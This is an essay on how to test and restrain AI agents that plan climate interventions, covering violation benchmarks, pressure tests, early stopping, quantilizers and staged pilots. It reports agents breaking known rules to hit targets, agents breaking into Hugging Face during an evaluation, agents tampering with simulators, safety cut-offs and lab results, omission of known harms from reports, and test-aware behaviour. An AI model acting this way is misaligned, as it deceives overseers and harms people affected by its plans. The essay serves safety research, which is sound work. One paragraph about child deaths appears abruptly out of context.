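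Newer models aren't reliably safer. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate was lower for five of the newer models and higher for four. The rate rose from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5.

The experiments do show that an agent can know a rule and still break it to reach a target, which would matter just as much for a climate planner. In a real example from July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues say those agents had learned to be persistent and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they couldn't solve.

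But someone had written down each rule in the simulated offices, and the ecological scenarios came with their harms built in. A planetary plan would also cause harms that nobody had listed. An agent could follow every rule in all three benchmarks and still miss a monsoon shift that its climate model doesn't simulate.

### A test for a planetary planner

A closer test would put the agent in a model that tracks land and food as well as temperature. Zhang and colleagues' carbon-price benchmark is a reasonable starting point once they have fixed its errors. Its software records the climate-economy model's responses over time, so testers can examine effects that the score leaves out.

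Testers would give the agent the same climate task many times and vary the pressure. In one version, they would ask neutrally for a plan that meets the target. In others, they would call the temperature the sole objective, threaten to replace the agent, or tell it to ignore side effects. They should also vary the source of the pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested agents on economic tasks, such as cutting labour costs without breaking a minimum-wage rule, and found that the same rule can lead to different behaviour depending on whether the pressure comes from the user, another party or the agent's own objective.

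Testers would also leave some measures out of the agent's score. If the agent clears 20 million hectares of forest when forest area is scored and 150 million when it isn't, the difference of 130 million hectares shows how much of its restraint depended on being scored. Repeating the comparison with drinking water, hunger and other effects would show whether the agent limits harm in general or only the harm it is scored on. The agent should be able to look up the unscored effects in some runs but not in others, so that testers can distinguish an agent that ignores damage it can see from one that can't see the damage.

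Someone other than the agent has to score the hidden effects, using files the agent can't change. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes an imagined agent that maintains a power grid's software. Its score depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests, so it loosens the safety cut-offs and alters the simulator. The clinical-trial agent did something similar with its lab results.

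Some tests will use a simplified climate model because the full one is too slow. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that simplification makes experiments feasible but limits which policies and dynamics researchers can explore. Testers should therefore rerun the final plans in the full model, and preferably in a second full model as well.

The last check is whether the agent reports harm without being asked. Testers would request a one-page plan for a minister without mentioning side effects. If the model shows wheat prices doubling in West Africa, they would check whether the plan includes this. They would then ask the agent directly whether the plan would harm anyone. If the agent disclosed the price rise only then, that would mean it knew about the harm and left it out.

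An agent that refuses every plan would pass most of these checks, so some tasks should have a harmless solution that the agent ought to accept. Northen and Wang included 16 such decisions, for example about controlling crop pests.

Even a perfect test result would leave a lot of doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in 40 scenarios, but its true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 8.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,700 independent scenarios without a failure. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and a simulated planet is easy to recognise as one. Failing the test is a good reason to reject an agent, but passing is only weak evidence of safety, and only for the version tested.

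### Stopping the search early

Designers can fix a bad target each time a test exposes a problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accepts that this can rule out any particular failure, but argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. If so, people also need to limit how hard the agent pursues whatever target it has.

The simplest limit is to stop optimizing early. In the land example, that would mean stopping once energy crops covered half the land. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested this by making agents pursue an imperfect reward harder and harder in small, randomly generated worlds. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

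They also worked out when the agent should stop. They treat each possible way of behaving as a point in space, and each reward as a direction in which behaviour can improve. Suppose the target's direction is at most 30° away from what people want. At first the agent can move straight towards the target, which also helps people. Eventually it reaches a physical limit and has to move along it, at some angle φ to the target's direction. In the worst case, that step is φ + 30° away from what people want. It does harm if that angle is more than 90°, so the agent should stop once φ exceeds 60°.

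The agent should therefore stop when φ reaches 60°. By then each unit of change brings only half the gain it would bring in the target's own direction, because cos 60° = 0.5. For a general angle θ, the agent stops once

gain in the target per unit of change < sin θ × the greatest possible gain per unit

People can apply this rule without knowing the true objective, as long as they know how far the target might be from it. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule always prevented the fall in true reward. It also lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world, because it stops as soon as continuing could reduce the reward for at least one objective within the angle.

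Nobody knows the angle for a target such as "lower CO2". If designers assume 30° and the real angle is 70°, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but for a planetary plan those experts would need the complete account of side effects that designers lack.

Stopping early also works only if the first steps of optimization help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with two faulty scores. One overrates options the system rarely chooses. Mild optimization of this score raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40. The other score makes its largest error on an option the system already chooses often, and the true reward falls from the start.

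The tax on fuel but not on forests may be closer to the second case. People routinely clear forest for crops, so a planner wouldn't have to search long to find the loophole.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives more reason for hope. It proves, under a mild condition, that however little designers tell an agent about what people want, some target pursued with some limited strength does better on average than acting without any information. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. But the theorem doesn't specify how strongly to optimize a given target, and a climate planner would have few chances to find out by trial and error.

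### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Another kind of restraint keeps the agent close to what people normally do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from an ordinary range of actions, each with a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random. If q is 0.1, it chooses from the top 10 percent.

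An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why this can help. Its numbers describe a language model's answers, but they could equally describe three climate plans:

| Plan | How often people choose it | Planner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Plan 3 is rare, has the highest score and is the worst for people. An ordinary optimizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has to fill its top tenth with all of plan 3's 2 percent and another 8 percent from plan 1, so it chooses plan 3 a fifth of the time. Other values of q give different results:

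| Rule | Chance of plan 3 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Copy people (q = 1) | 2% | 0.74 |
| q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| q = 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| Highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate q does better than either copying people or maximising the score, but a very small q does worse than copying people.

The general guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Keeping only the top fraction q means dividing the probabilities that remain by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

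Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If h(a) is the harm from action a, and h(a) is never negative, the expected harm is

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a)

The sum on the right is the ordinary level of harm. If this level is 0.001 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best of the strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

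If an ordinary plan has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the bound allows a 10 percent chance, which may be far too high for a planet. Keeping it below 1 in 10,000 with the same q would require that no more than one ordinary plan in a million ends in disaster, and nobody has enough planetary plans to check that.

Nobody has a safe range of ordinary plans either. No government has restored the atmosphere, so a range based on past policies might contain no plan that reaches the target. The range could also come from published climate scenarios, but Rogelj and colleagues found that virtually all of those that aimed at an end-of-century goal exceeded the limit first. A quantilizer choosing among them would almost certainly do the same, because quantilizers protect against strange plans but not against faults that most ordinary plans share.

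The guarantee also depends on h(a) never being negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how it weakens when unscored effects can also be good. Suppose 99 percent of ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 1, such as cleaner air, and the other 1 percent do hidden harm of 99. The average is zero, so ordinary plans look harmless on average. If the harmful plans also cut CO2 the most, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always pick one of them. Designers therefore have to add up the harms without subtracting the benefits.

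Carey also tested quantilizers in three video games, where neural networks learned from recordings of people playing. The quantilizers beat an ordinary optimizer in all three games. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the human players in one game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two, including the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee.

### Many small choices

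The bound covers only one choice, but a climate planner would make many. If it made 15 decisions this century, with a bound of 0.1 for each, the expected number of disasters could be as high as 1.5, so the guarantee would be useless.

The risk can be even greater over a sequence of choices. Suppose a disaster happens only if the planner makes three unusual choices in a row, each of which people make 1 percent of the time. People would make all three with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make all three every time if each scores best at its step.

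Choosing a whole programme at once avoids this problem. If the disastrous sequence makes up a millionth of ordinary programmes, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it at most once in 10,000 times. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that computing a policy of this general kind isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization when the world has a finite number of states. It assumes that the unknown harm is a penalty added to the reward. That may not suit a rainforest that collapses after too much clearing, unless the model's states include how much forest has already gone. Designers would also need to work out which century-long programmes count as ordinary, which is even harder than doing so for single decisions.

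### Acting in stages

People can also let the planner act in small steps, starting with ones they can undo. A government can reopen a mothballed coal plant fairly quickly, but it can't bring back an old forest within a lifetime. If two plans score about the same, the reversible one is better because people can still change course later.

A pilot is useful only if it teaches people something before they have to decide. Suppose a full programme has an 80 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 20 percent chance of doing harm of 300. Starting at full scale is worth 80 − 60 = 20 on average. A pilot at a tenth of the size would limit the harm to 30 if it revealed the problem. Let s be the chance that it does so, and let d be the benefit lost to the delay if the programme is safe. If people go ahead unless the pilot reveals harm, its average value is:

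0.8(100 − d) − 0.2[30s + 300(1 − s)] = 20 + 54s − 0.8d

If the loss from delay is 10, a pilot that always reveals the harm raises the value from 20 to 66, while one that never reveals it lowers the value to 12. The pilot breaks even at a 15 percent chance of detecting the harm, so even a fairly poor test can justify the delay.

Some planetary pilots would fall below that. By the earlier calculation, a cooling programme run at a tenth of full strength would need thousands of years to reveal that the full programme would cut rainfall by 5 percent. Energy crops are easier to test, because a trial on a few farms can measure yields and soil carbon within years. But such a trial wouldn't show how food prices would change if half the world planted them.

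An agent could use what it learns to improve its target as well as its plan. Karwowski and colleagues suggest an agent that starts with a rough reward and asks for more information when uncertainty about that reward begins to affect its choices. They explored this only briefly. A climate planner built this way might cut emissions from coal without asking, then stop and ask about forests before planting its first energy crops.

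Treating everyone in the district of 100,000 children prevented about 200 deaths a year, so postponing the programme for two years to study resistance would lead to about 400 preventable deaths.

The planet keeps warming while an AI climate planner sits idle, because each year without cuts adds about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 to the air. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by contrast, treats an idle agent as safe because the power company can go on running its grid as before. While people wait for the results of a climate pilot, they should therefore continue with measures whose side effects they already understand, such as closing coal plants, and hold back only the parts of the plan they couldn't undo.
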